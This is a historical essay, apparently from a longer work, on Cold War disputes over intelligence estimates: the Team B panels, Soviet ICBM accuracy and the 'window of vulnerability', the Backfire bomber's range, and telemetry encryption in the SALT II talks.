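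The agencies did not expect the Soviet Union to match the accuracy of the Minuteman II, an American missile of the 1960s, until 1982. "What have the Soviets been doing?" Foster asked. Teller wanted the forecasts to reflect what was technically possible as well as what analysts observed. He asked whether the analysts had consulted Charles Stark Draper, the leading American designer of guidance systems. Stoertz replied that analysts had to use the data from Soviet tests. He added that the Soviet warheads were so powerful that they would pose a major threat to the silos in the coming years even with the accuracy the agencies had forecast.

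The argument then turned to the SS-9, which the Soviet Union had been testing for more than a decade. Albert Latter, a nuclear physicist, had estimated its accuracy by a different method, and Foster complained that the agencies did not even mention Latter's result as an alternative. Teller said the difference mattered as much as an eightfold increase in the warhead's yield. The distance at which an explosion destroys a silo grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so eight times the yield doubles the distance, which has the same effect as halving the CEP. Latter's CEP was therefore probably about half the agencies' estimate.

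Stoertz answered that the most knowledgeable analysts in the government had examined Latter's method and rejected it for three reasons, which the notes do not record. Foster said that nobody had disputed the method. Stoertz suggested that Foster meant "refuted", and conceded that the agencies had almost no chance of refuting it with data from distant sensors. The agencies also could not average the two results, because the methods were independent and led to different conclusions.

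Foster took this to mean that the accuracy data supported two conclusions, "we have a serious problem or we don't have a problem", and he thought the agencies should report the best and worst cases that the data allowed. George Carver, who supervised the estimates, objected that a president needed to know what was most likely and could not do much with two extremes. Stoertz added that his analysts had already made several assumptions in the Soviet Union's favor. For example, they had assumed that Soviet engineers would correct the problems with their MIRVs, and that within a few years missiles in service would perform nearly as well as their design allowed.

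Teller and Foster were right that the agencies could not prove their figure. But weak evidence sets no limit on a worst-case estimate, and both men relied on American experience in place of evidence. Foster was surprised that Soviet engineers had not caught up with American ones, and Teller wanted an American designer to guess what the Soviet engineers could do. Analysts had misjudged the SS-6's weight and thrust by reasoning in much the same way.

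### Team B

The board's chairman, George Anderson, had already proposed to President Gerald Ford in August 1975 that outside experts analyze the agencies' evidence and see whether they reached the same conclusions. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, persuaded the board to examine the 1975 estimate first. In *Briefing Notes Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through the Mid 1980s*, Colby (1975) defended his analysts' work. He sent a copy to Brent Scowcroft, Ford's national security adviser, because he feared that Ford would otherwise get "a very erroneous impression" of that work.

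The board found weaknesses in the 1975 estimate and repeated its proposal in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed to it. The board's committee on the estimates consisted of Teller, Foster and Robert Galvin, who had praised the 1975 estimate at the December meeting. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), members of the board helped choose the experts. The experts formed three panels, together known as Team B. One panel, led by Roland Herbst according to Powerbase's *Team B*, studied Soviet missile accuracy. The other two studied air defenses and Soviet objectives.

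The accuracy panel challenged the agencies' figure of 470 m and judged the new Soviet missiles more accurate. Its instructions made this conclusion likely. The board had asked the panels whether the existing data *would support* conclusions different from the agencies', and a short test series usually supports a range of figures. In the example of 17 missiles, a measured CEP of 400 m was compatible with a true CEP of 330 m or 500 m. An outside expert could therefore argue for a smaller CEP without finding a mistake in the agencies' work.

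The Senate committee did not try to decide who was right, but it thought this part of the experiment had gone well. The technical panels and the government's analysts had argued over the evidence and influenced each other, and the committee found the panels' contribution constructive.

It was much more critical of the panel on Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia, led the panel, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, the former SALT negotiator. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) explained that the organizers had deliberately chosen members with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. The members had twelve weeks, which they admitted was too short.

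Their main charge was that the agencies relied too heavily on "hard data" from technical sensors and interpreted it with American ideas, which Pipes and his colleagues called "mirror-imaging". American officials generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the agencies assumed that Soviet leaders did too and wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack. The panel argued that Soviet doctrine instead treated deterrence and fighting a war as complementary. It concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, that they sought superiority in every kind of weapon, and that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

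The panel was right to warn against mirror-imaging, but it replaced American assumptions about Soviet intentions with its own reading of Soviet doctrine and behavior, which it could test no better than the agencies could. In some cases it treated missing evidence as a bad sign, so neither finding a weapon nor failing to find one could have reassured it. Garthoff notes that the panel considered it ominous that American intelligence had found no sign of a Soviet program to detect submarines by means other than sound.

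The Senate committee concluded that the panel's membership had predetermined its findings. It also faulted the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate well-known, articulate opponents. Senator Gary Hart called the experiment "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the government's side was hardly a group of doves, since the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department. The panel's conclusions soon leaked to the press. In a letter accompanying the 1976 estimate, now in the CIA's files, the writer complained of "selective leaks" and the allegations they had inspired.

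The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends Team B, crediting it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. Its editors think that mirror-imaging still distorts American estimates of rivals. Garthoff, who had criticized this school of thought in print since 1978, thinks virtually all of the panel's criticisms were wrong. For instance, the Soviet Union did not deploy the mobile missile defense that the panel forecast, and it never turned its SS-20 missiles into ICBMs. He also says that Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of their military spending when the panel described a relentless buildup.

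### The tests of October 1977

The estimates issued after 1976 generally gave the first Soviet missiles with MIRVs a CEP of about 400 m. Podvig attributes this change to Team B's challenge. Garthoff says that where the agencies seemed to adopt Team B's technical criticisms, new evidence had persuaded them. The timing is consistent with both explanations. Stoertz had told the board in December 1975, before Team B existed, that the agencies considered Soviet ICBMs somewhat more accurate than they had a year earlier.

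A much larger revision came after October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its three missiles with MIRVs, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. Soviet engineers had changed mainly the guidance system and the bus, so satellite photographs could reveal little about the improvement, and analysts had to judge it from the flight tests.

The agencies estimated that the improved missiles had a CEP of 220 to 280 m. Garthoff attributes this estimate to test results that were better than analysts had expected. Podvig adds that the agencies had forecast a new generation of missiles for the early 1980s, with a CEP of about 280 m, and apparently took the improved versions to be that generation arriving early. If so, their forecast influenced how they interpreted the tests. The agencies were right that the missiles had improved, but Soviet test records that became available decades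 later put the CEP at 350 to 430 m.

The new figure also changed when the agencies expected the Minuteman force to be in serious danger. In 1973 they had expected this by 1982, and in 1974 they had revised the estimate to between 1981 and 1985. By 1978 they expected the silos to be vulnerable in 1980 or 1981.

### One warhead against one silo

The link between accuracy and danger is a short formula. If warheads scatter around their target in a bell-shaped pattern, the probability that one lands close enough to destroy a silo is

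*P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)*

where *LR* is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the probability is one half, as the definition of CEP requires.

Podvig's model treats a Minuteman silo as destroyed if the blast pressure on it reaches 1,500 pounds per square inch. Using a common approximation for explosions at ground level, a warhead of 0.4 megatons, the yield he lists for the SS-19, produces that pressure out to about 300 m. With a CEP of 250 m, the exponent is (300/250)², or 1.44, and

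*P = 1 − 0.5^1.44 ≈ 0.63*

If two warheads succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail to destroy the silo is 0.37 × 0.37, or 0.14, so the chance that at least one destroys it is 0.86. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates. The last column uses Podvig's assumption that only 85 percent of the missiles work.

| CEP | Where the figure comes from | One warhead | Two warheads | Two warheads, 85% reliable |
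|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 m | Agencies in 1974, first missiles with MIRVs | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 400 m | Agencies after 1976, the same missiles | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 280 m | Agencies after the 1977 tests, upper figure | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 250 m | Middle of that range | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 220 m | Lower figure | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The change from 470 to 400 m, which Team B and the agencies had argued over, adds only about 10 percentage points, while the change from 400 to 250 m adds more than 30. So the agencies' interpretation of the 1977 tests contributed far more to the alarm than any influence Team B had on their accuracy figures.

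The formula leaves out several things that would matter in a real attack, including fratricide, in which the blast, radiation and debris from the first explosion can destroy or deflect the second warhead. In the extreme case, the second warhead helps only if the first never arrives. With a CEP of 250 m and 85 percent reliability, the chance of destroying the silo then falls from 0.79 to 0.62.

The two shots may also fail together. If an unsuspected error on the longer route to America shifted every warhead in the same direction, a second shot would probably miss as well. Soviet planners could not have measured that error in advance, because they could not test their missiles on that route. The formula also applies only to a single silo. An attack on the whole force would have required crews to launch hundreds of missiles on a precise schedule, which nobody had ever tried.

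### The argument for a window

Nitze and the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that opposed détente and the SALT negotiations, were among those who thought Soviet leaders were building up their forces to gain the ability to strike first. They based this view on the size of the Soviet missiles, the number of their warheads and their growing accuracy.

In 1976 Nitze had argued that the important measure was what each side would have left after a first strike. He compared the throw-weight of the surviving missiles and bombers, which analysts called residual potential. The intelligence agencies began making such comparisons at about the same time. In 1978 they estimated that about 650 of the 1,400 Soviet ICBMs in silos could survive an American attack. They projected that by 1988 about 670 Soviet ICBMs could survive two warheads per silo, but no more than about 17 of the 1,000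 American ones. For so few to survive, each Soviet warhead would have needed about an 87 percent chance of arriving and destroying its target, so very few missiles could have failed to work.

By the late 1970s American debates often started from the claim that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of the American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own. The figure corresponds to 210 SS-18s carrying ten warheads each, or almost exactly two warheads for every one of the 1,054 American silos. The Soviet Union would still have had nearly 1,200 ICBMs left.

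Those who feared such an attack acknowledged that the United States would still have its submarines and many of its bombers, but they held that only the ICBMs could attack Soviet silos effectively. Without them, an American president would have to choose between accepting the loss and attacking Soviet cities, and the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in reply. A rational president might therefore do nothing. Knowing this, Soviet leaders could take greater risks in a crisis or expand their influence abroad without firing a missile. The danger would last until the mid to late 1980s, when the United States would deploy new missiles that could survive an attack and destroy silos. Supporters of the argument called this period the "window of vulnerability".

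The official figures continued to support the first step of the argument. In their 1981 estimate, issued in March 1982, the agencies wrote that a well-executed strike with two warheads per silo could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force, and would be able to destroy about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. The simple model gives a result close to 75 to 80 percent for a CEP of 250 m and 85 percent reliability.

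### The objections

Critics could accept these figures and still reject the conclusion. The United States had more warheads than the Soviet Union in 1980, about 9,200 to 6,000 by Garthoff's count, and most of the American warheads were not in silos. In December 1980 the agencies estimated that the submarines alone or the bombers alone could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet Union's economic value. A Soviet ICBM took about half an hour to arrive. In that time bombers on alert could take off, and Soviet planners could not be sure that the president would not launch the Minutemen before the warheads landed.

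Critics also doubted that Soviet leaders would trust a calculation with so many uncertain assumptions. In 1975 the agencies had likewise written that the Soviets would be uncertain about the outcome of an attack on the silos. Foster had objected that no evidence supported this. He was right that nobody had direct evidence of Soviet confidence, but that included supporters of the window argument, whose conclusion required Soviet leaders to be very confident.

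Soviet civil defense was part of the dispute, because a government that could protect its population would have less to fear from retaliation. Team B's objectives panel and Air Force intelligence regarded Soviet shelters and evacuation plans as preparation for winning a war. The CIA then estimated that an American attack would promptly kill about 85 million Soviet people if the Soviet Union had made little or no preparation, about 60 million if everyone who could fit into the urban shelters reached them in time, and about 15 million if the government had also evacuated the cities. It concluded that even the best of these outcomes would not encourage Soviet leaders to risk a nuclear war.

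But the argument's supporters could accept those casualty figures too, because they thought the president would never order the retaliation. The disagreement was then about what an American president would do after losing his ICBMs and what Soviet leaders expected him to do, and better measurements of the SS-18 could not have settled either question.

By February 1983 the agencies had become more cautious about such calculations. They still described the SS-18 and SS-19 as able to destroy hardened targets in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982-92* (1983), and still believed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to win a nuclear war. But they left out comparisons of what each side would have after a first strike, and wrote that "simplified" comparisons could not convey how well Soviet forces would fight. They also thought Soviet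 leaders believed that either country could devastate the other even after absorbing an attack. If so, Soviet leaders did not see the window of vulnerability that worried Nitze.

### The MX and the Scowcroft Commission

The accuracy estimates had already influenced American policy. According to the New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985), officials said President Jimmy Carter's negotiators first focused on the SS-18 and tried to limit the size and destructive power of missiles. After the CIA reported in 1977 that the accuracy of both the SS-18 and the SS-19 was improving faster than expected, the administration accepted an overall limit on the number of missiles with MIRVs. It set aside its attempt to limit destructive power, partly because the Soviet Union resisted. The shift made sense if the smaller SS-19 could also destroy silos, because restricting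 the SS-18 would then have removed only part of the danger.

The estimates also strengthened the case for the MX, a large and accurate American ICBM with ten warheads. Its supporters said the United States needed to match the Soviet ability to destroy silos. But if Soviet missiles could destroy Minutemen in their silos, they could destroy an MX in a silo too, and a missile with ten warheads would be a more tempting target than a Minuteman with three. This made it difficult to decide where to put the MX. The Reagan administration considered alternatives such as the Dense Pack scheme of 1982 but could not get one adopted.

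In January 1983 Reagan appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, who had been Ford's adviser during the Team B affair, to settle the question. The commission reported in April that a Soviet attack had virtually no chance of disarming the United States. Garthoff notes that the commission, like the agencies in 1973, pointed out that the United States had built submarines and bombers as well as ICBMs so that it could lose one of the three and still retaliate. The commission recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos.

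The commission used the agencies' older, more alarming estimates of Soviet accuracy, which the agencies revised only after the commission had reported. Its members rejected the window of vulnerability even though they assumed that Soviet missiles were about as accurate as Nitze's side feared.

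## 1974 to 1979: The dispute over the Backfire bomber's range

In November 1974 Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed that SALT II would limit each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. They did not settle whether the Tu-22M, a new Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire, was a heavy bomber. The Soviet Union already had more than 2,400 such launchers and bombers, so it would have to scrap one for every Backfire counted under the limit. The answer seemed to depend on how far the Backfire could fly, and by the end of 1976 American estimates ran from 3,525 to 5,400 nautical miles (6,500 to 10,000 km).

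### Calculating a range from photographs

Analysts had to estimate the Backfire's range from its size, because bombers rarely fly as far as they can and observers cannot see how much fuel is left after a long flight. According to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*, an American satellite first photographed the aircraft in August 1969 at its factory in Kazan. By the mid-1970s the best satellites showed details smaller than 30 cm, and interpreters could check their measurements against aircraft of known size on the same airfields. Engineers used the outer dimensions to estimate how much of the inside could hold fuel, then had to assume how efficient the engines were and how the crew would fly.

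The standard equation for a jet's cruising range is

*R = (V × E / c) × ln(W₁ / W₂)*

where *V* is the speed, *E* the lift the aircraft gets for each unit of drag, *c* the weight of fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust, and *W₁* and *W₂* the weights at the start and end of the cruise.

Croker (1980), in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, collected the weights published at the time. He was an Air Force colonel writing a case study for a State Department seminar. The aircraft weighed 52 tonnes empty, carried 68 tonnes of fuel, and could take off at 122.5 tonnes, which left about 2 tonnes for weapons. It cruised at Mach 0.82, or about 470 knots at high altitude. Suppose that *E* is 12 and *c* is 0.9. The first part of the equation is then about 6,270 nautical miles, and

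*R = 6,270 × ln(122.5 / 54.4) ≈ 5,100 nautical miles*

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. It ignores the climb and any reserve of fuel.

| Assumption | Range in nautical miles | Range in km |
|---|---|---|
| 68 tonnes of fuel, high and subsonic all the way | 5,100 | 9,400 |
| The engines burn a tenth more fuel | 4,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 tonnes of weapons, and less fuel to make room for the weight | 4,300 | 7,900 |
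| 1,000 nautical miles flown low or supersonic, at twice the fuel per mile | 4,100 | 7,600 |
| The tanks hold only 50 tonnes | 4,100 | 7,600 |
| 50 tonnes, and the engines burn a tenth more | 3,700 | 6,900 |
| 50 tonnes, plus 20 tonnes from a tanker 2,000 nautical miles out | 5,600 | 10,300 |

Washington is about 3,600 nautical miles from Murmansk, which is near the bases in the far northwest from which Backfires flew reconnaissance missions. Havana is another 1,000 miles beyond Washington. A crew would therefore need a range of at least 4,600 miles to bomb Washington and land in Cuba, which is possible with 68 tonnes of fuel but not with 50. Returning to Murmansk would require more than 7,000 miles, and nobody claimed the aircraft could fly that far. Seattle is about 2,100 miles from Anadyr, in the far northeast of Siberia, and by every estimate a Backfire could reach it on a one-way flight.

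So "intercontinental" had no fixed meaning for a bomber. Even the lowest estimate of the Backfire's range would have met the 5,500 km threshold that defined an ICBM, but a missile, unlike a bomber, does not have to return. In the spring of 1975 a working group of the American delegation tried to define a heavy bomber, but its debates became so bitter that the head of the delegation ordered it to stop.

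### The rival estimates

At first the American agencies largely agreed on the Backfire's range. In July 1975 Colby, the director of central intelligence, told Ford that it was comparable to the Bison's, according to the minutes in *National Security Council Meeting on SALT Issues* (Kissinger, 1975). The Soviet Union had already accepted that the Bison, the bomber at the center of the 1950s bomber gap, would count toward the SALT limits. Duckett, the CIA's science chief, added that the Backfire could refuel in flight and the Bison could not.

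The CIA had already told the other agencies about its new analysis in April 1975, and in 1976 it lowered its estimate of the bomber's range, apparently by about 1,200 nautical miles. The Air Force's head of intelligence, Major General George Keegan, demanded to know why the CIA's estimate was so far below everyone else's. The Air Force's own Foreign Technology Division, the Royal Air Force, and two American manufacturers, North American Rockwell and General Dynamics, had all produced higher estimates.

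The CIA replied that these studies had all assumed that fuel filled most of the bomber's available space, that its engine was an improved version of the one in the Soviet supersonic airliner, and that its aerodynamics were the best possible for takeoff and cruise. If so, the studies' agreement was little evidence that these assumptions were right. The CIA said it had new information, most of which remains secret. The markings on its reply indicate satellite photographs and intercepted communications, and The Space Review cites a source who says the agency also had telemetry from Backfire test flights.

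Keegan also argued that the second version, the Backfire B, must fly farther than the first because it had longer wings and lacked the first version's bulky pods. The CIA cited an unpublished NASA study that found the extra drag of the larger wing canceled the benefit. A Navy intelligence officer who reviewed the dispute in August 1976 wrote that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

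In December 1976 the agencies printed both positions in their annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces.

| Source | Date | Range without refueling | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early analysis, reported by Croker | Early 1970s | 4,775–5,200 nautical miles | Intercontinental at high altitude |
| CIA | July 1975 | Comparable to the Bison | Use against the United States "an open question" |
| CIA and State Department | December 1976 | 3,525–4,150 nautical miles | Marginal capability against the United States |
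| Air Force | December 1976 | 5,400 nautical miles | Significant capability, and some aircraft would have American targets |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | December 1976 | No separate figure; well above the CIA's, according to Croker | Significant capability |

The agencies agreed that the Backfire's main missions were attacks on ships and on land targets around the edges of the Soviet Union, but they disagreed about its possible use against the United States. The CIA thought that Soviet planners who wanted to send many Backfires there would first improve the aircraft or build tankers to refuel it, and it saw no sign of either. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Air Force replied that the Soviet Union could use whatever range the aircraft had whenever it chose.

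### Whose policy did the numbers serve?

Each side accused the other of distorting the figures to support its position on SALT. Secretary of State Kissinger wanted a treaty and had told reporters just after Vladivostok that the Backfire would not count. In August 1976 a newspaper column, which survives as the CIA's *Reckless Concession* (1976), complained that the agency had suddenly halved the bomber's range and that this was "politically convenient" for an administration looking for an excuse to concede. George Bush, who had replaced Colby, sent the column to the White House and wrote in a note that such articles made him want to "climb a wall".

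The column exaggerated the change. The CIA's new figures were between 65 and 77 percent of the Air Force's. The timing doesn't fit the charge well either, since the agency had begun its new analysis by April 1975 and was still giving Ford the inconvenient comparison with the Bison that July. The United States still formally maintained at the talks that the Backfire was a heavy bomber, so the lower estimate undermined the government's argument. Croker reports that disagreement between the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had already convinced the head of the delegation, U. Alexis Johnson, that the American case was weak.

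The accusation against the Air Force is more specific, but it rests on one man's story. The CIA had hired the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas to analyze the Backfire. Years later, one of the company's engineers told the aviation writer Bill Sweetman that Keegan had threatened the company's F-15 fighter contract unless the team changed its numbers, and that the chief executive refused. Robert Clark, who wrote a textbook on intelligence analysis, says instead that the CIA and Air Force intelligence each hired a separate McDonnell Douglas team, that the teams reached different ranges, and that each side accused the other of slanting the evidence. The Space Review found no sign that the Air Force had hired a team. But Croker, who interviewed officials in 1980, writes that McDonnell Douglas studied the aircraft in St. Louis and that the Defense Intelligence Agency also asked the company's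 California branch for a study. Clark may therefore be right that there were two teams, but the second may have worked for that agency rather than the Air Force.

The gap can be explained without either charge. Clark points out that an American bomber of the Backfire's size could easily have had intercontinental range, but Soviet bombers used more fuel. Analysts who expected a new Soviet intercontinental bomber and judged the Backfire by American engineering would have reached a high estimate in good faith.

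### From an estimate to a declaration

Before the CIA changed its figures, the White House had already begun to look for an alternative to counting the Backfire as a heavy bomber. In his briefing paper for the July 1975 meeting, Kissinger told Ford that the aircraft's capability could justify classing it as one, but that the Soviet Union would never agree to count it. He expected at most a limit on tankers and a commitment to use the Backfire only around the Soviet periphery. A few days later, in Helsinki, Brezhnev assured Ford that the Backfire could not be used against the United States.

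American negotiators spent the next four years trying to get something firmer. In January 1976 Kissinger offered to leave out the 120 Backfires already built if later ones counted. When the Soviets refused, he proposed a limit of 275 until 1982, and they refused that too. They argued that the Backfire was a medium bomber. If the United States insisted on counting it, the Soviets could also reopen the question of American aircraft in Europe, which could reach Soviet territory but were left out of the treaty. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, cared more about protecting American cruise missiles. Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff kept insisting that the Backfire count, on the principle that a treaty should limit what weapons can do, whatever their owner intends.

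In September 1977 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, suggested a letter of assurances that would include the aircraft's specifications. But the statement Brezhnev handed Carter in Vienna on 16 June 1979, two days before the signing, contained none. In it, the Soviet Union described the Backfire as a medium bomber and declared that it "does not intend to give this airplane the capability of operating at intercontinental distances". It pledged not to enable the aircraft to strike American territory, either by increasing its radius of action or by refueling it in flight, and not to raise the "present rate" of production.

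Carter asked Brezhnev to confirm that the Soviet Union was building 30 Backfires a year, and Gromyko refused to answer. The argument lasted until the next day, when Carter pounded the table and Brezhnev finally confirmed the figure, adding, "There, another Soviet concession!"

### What could be checked

The production rate was the most useful part of the promise because it was a number and American satellites could watch the factory. Photo interpreters later estimated that the Kazan factory had produced 30.5 Backfires in the year to July 1983, which was as close to the promised rate as anyone could expect to measure. Even so, Senator Carl Levin wondered whether building 31 or 32 aircraft in a year would be grounds for abandoning the treaty. The limit also held down the size of the force. In 1984 the Soviet Union had 235 Backfires, less than half the 500 that Team B had predicted.

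Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told senators in 1977 that satellites and other national technical means could detect the Soviet Union pairing tankers with Backfires. But a tanker that served other bombers in peacetime could refuel Backfires in a war. The promise not to give the Backfire the ability to refuel in flight also seemed odd, because every Backfire that American analysts had seen by 1976 already had a refueling probe.

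The promise on range was the weakest. The statement gave no range, fuel load or weight against which to measure an increase. The Pentagon thought that Soviet engineers could quickly add fuel tanks under the wings or in the weapons bay, and a panel of the House Armed Services Committee concluded that national technical means could miss significant improvements entirely. When Carter said that he would treat any significant increase in range or payload as a breach, the Soviets answered that his interpretation did not bind them. The American agencies also agreed that the Backfire already had some ability to reach the United States. A draft report by the Senate Armed Services Committee called the statement "an assurance that does not assure" and said it was false.

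The Senate Foreign Relations Committee was more patient and thought the United States would probably notice a large effort to prepare Backfires for attacks on America, though it could not rule out Soviet plans to use them as a reserve. It wanted the Soviet Union to agree explicitly that Brezhnev's words were legally binding. Such an agreement would have addressed the legal question but would not have helped analysts estimate the bomber's range.

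### The real range

In early 1977 the magazine *Aviation Week* printed a grainy photograph of a Backfire in flight. Sweetman, then at the British magazine *Flight International*, and a colleague used it to draw the aircraft to scale and work out where its fuel could go. They concluded that the thin outer wings could hold little, and that tanks far forward in the fuselage would upset the aircraft's balance as they emptied. They estimated that it carried 50 tonnes of fuel. In 1992 Sweetman saw a fact sheet from Tupolev, the aircraft's designers, that gave 54 tonnes. The figure of 68 tonnes in the published tables was about a quarter too high.

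The Space Review reports that the Backfire's actual range was 3,700 nautical miles (6,800 km), near the bottom of the CIA's 1976 estimate and 1,700 nautical miles below the Air Force's. A crew flying straight from Murmansk might just have reached Washington with no fuel in reserve, so the CIA's word "marginal" was fair. The CIA had corrected its own earlier estimate, having told the president as late as July 1975 that the Backfire could fly as far as the Bison.

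## 1974 to 1979: Negotiating the limit on telemetry encryption

Brezhnev's promise about the Backfire contained no figure for its range, so no measurement could show that he had broken it. The SALT II negotiators agreed on stricter rules for missiles, including limits on weight. American analysts estimated the weight of Soviet missiles largely from telemetry, and the Soviet Union had begun to encrypt some of it. The two governments therefore had to agree on how much of its test data a country could hide.

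### The limits that needed telemetry

The treaty, *SALT II* (1979), kept the Vladivostok limit of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, to fall to 2,250 in 1981, with lower ceilings for missiles with MIRVs. Analysts could check these totals from satellite photographs. The treaty also barred each side from developing an ICBM heavier than the Soviet SS-18, the heaviest already in service, in either launch-weight (the weight of the loaded missile at liftoff) or throw-weight. Each side could deploy only one new type of light ICBM, and a modified missile counted as a new type if, among other things, either weight had changed by more than five percent.

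These clauses defined the heaviest permitted missile as the heaviest that either side had deployed on the day of signature, without giving tonnages. The Soviet Union did not declare the throw-weight of its missiles until 1991, so American analysts had to estimate both the limit and the missile they were comparing with it.

| Limit in SALT II | What telemetry could show | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
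| Number of launchers | Nothing | Satellite photographs |
| Launch-weight | Acceleration, propellant flow and tank levels | Photographs, which give a rough size |
| Throw-weight | Acceleration at the end of the last burn, and readings from the bus | Very little |
| Reentry vehicles on existing missiles: ten on the SS-18, six on the SS-19, four on the SS-17 | Each release | Radars and cameras, which can count the objects |
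| Release maneuvers, which may not outnumber the permitted reentry vehicles | Steering and release, even if the bus lets nothing go | Radar tracks of the bus |
| Weight of each reentry vehicle on a missile with several, which may not be less than that of the lightest already tested | The jump in the bus's acceleration after a release | Radar, which shows how quickly a warhead slows in the atmosphere |

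Without the rule on maneuvers, Soviet engineers could have had an SS-18 release ten reentry vehicles and then maneuver as if to aim an eleventh, and a radar would still have counted only ten objects.

Telemetry could also show the weight of a reentry vehicle, because a bus accelerates more easily as it gets lighter. If its engine produces the same thrust before and after a release, and the acceleration rises from *a₁* to *a₂*, the reentry vehicle's share of the total weight before release is

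*1 − a₁/a₂*

If the acceleration rises from 0.50 to 0.54 meters per second squared when the bus releases a reentry vehicle, that vehicle made up 7.4 percent of the combined weight. If the bus and its load weighed 6 tonnes before the release, the reentry vehicle weighs about 440 kg. Analysts could calculate the percentage without calibrating the accelerometer, but they would need another source for the 6-tonne figure.

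A tester could block such calculations by encrypting very little of the telemetry. Robinson (1979), in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, quoted an American official who worried about losing the channel for fuel flow. In the earlier example of a second stage, the acceleration trace showed that the burnout weight was 0.4 times the propellant weight. The tank levels showed that the stage burned 20 tonnes of propellant, so its burnout weight was 8 tonnes. If the tester had encrypted the tank levels and propellant flow, analysts would have known the ratio but neither weight. If the tester had encrypted the acceleration instead, they would have known the propellant weight but not what the stage was carrying.

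Encrypting three or four channels might be enough to hide a missile's throw-weight, while a tester could encrypt dozens of channels on guidance and electronics without hindering verification of any treaty limit. Analysts could sometimes reconstruct a missing channel from others, for instance by calculating propellant flow from the falling tank levels. The effect of encrypting one channel therefore depended on which others they could still read.

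### The word nobody could use

The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had encoded some telemetry channels since the mid-1970s. Robinson wrote that the United States complained in the Standing Consultative Commission and that the Soviets stopped until 1978. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Soviets first encoded information bearing on throw-weight and reentry vehicles in July 1978. If so, the earlier encryption probably covered other data, and American officials had less reason to press the matter.

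It is not clear how the American negotiators worded their complaint. The Post reported that for several years the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations forbade them to mention telemetry to the Soviets, even while they were trying to restrict "deliberate concealment measures". They may have complained in general terms about concealment at test ranges, as they had in early 1975.

The order can't have kept the interception itself secret, because Soviet engineers knew that their signals reached ships and stations abroad, and Soviet ships recorded American signals in the same way. American officials could still protect how much they had understood, including which channels their analysts had identified. They also had reason to hide how much they relied on the signals. One American weapons expert told Robinson that the Soviets had been working on recoverable tape capsules "ever since" they discovered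 this.

Eventually a Soviet negotiator used the word himself, after which the Americans could discuss the subject. The Post gave neither his name nor the date. It must have happened after January 1977, because Carter's negotiators were under the same order, and probably before October 1978, when Secretary of State Vance raised the coding of test data in Moscow.

### A full ban, a list or a general rule

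The CIA and other intelligence agencies wanted a complete ban on encryption. A ban would have been the easiest rule to monitor, because a listener can usually tell that a signal is scrambled without knowing what it contains, and nobody would have had to prove that the hidden data mattered. But a ban would also have bound the United States, which encrypted some of its own tests. The Post reported that American negotiators thought the Soviets would never accept one.

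In July 1977, Carter's senior advisers decided to push for a ban on all forms of telemetry denial, including storing data in capsules, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. Admiral Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, would not yet say whether the United States should propose it to the Soviets. By December 1978 he was the ban's main supporter. Beecher (1978) reported in the Boston Globe article *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating* that Turner had told the White House he would be "duty bound" to warn the Senate how hard the treaty would be to verify without a ban. His caution in 1977 probably came from fear of revealing how much the CIA relied on the signals, a risk that mattered less once the Soviet Union had encrypted the data he needed most.

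A list of protected channels would have specified exactly what each side could not encrypt. But American analysts had worked out which measurement each Soviet channel carried, and listing the channels would have shown Soviet engineers which identifications were correct. The engineers could then have rearranged the channels before the next test. A list of quantities, such as acceleration and fuel flow, would have revealed less, since any rocket engineer could guess that those mattered. Vance may have proposed something close to a list of quantities in October 1978. According to Beecher, Vance asked for a written understanding on which test data the two sides could scramble, and the Soviets refused.

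Many members of the American delegation preferred a general rule that would prohibit encryption only when it interfered with verification. Under this rule, they would not have to reveal what American analysts could read, and each side could keep encrypting data unrelated to the treaty. Paul Warnke, the chief negotiator until late 1978, and Ralph Earle, who succeeded him, expected to notice quickly if the Soviet Union hid something important.

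Accounts differ on whether the United States ever formally proposed a full ban. The Post reported that it did not. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the delegation, remembered the American position as "No encryption, period." The advisers' decision of July 1977 may explain the difference. A full ban was an American goal for a time, but the administration seems to have proposed only milder limits to the Soviets.

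### What the Soviets suspected

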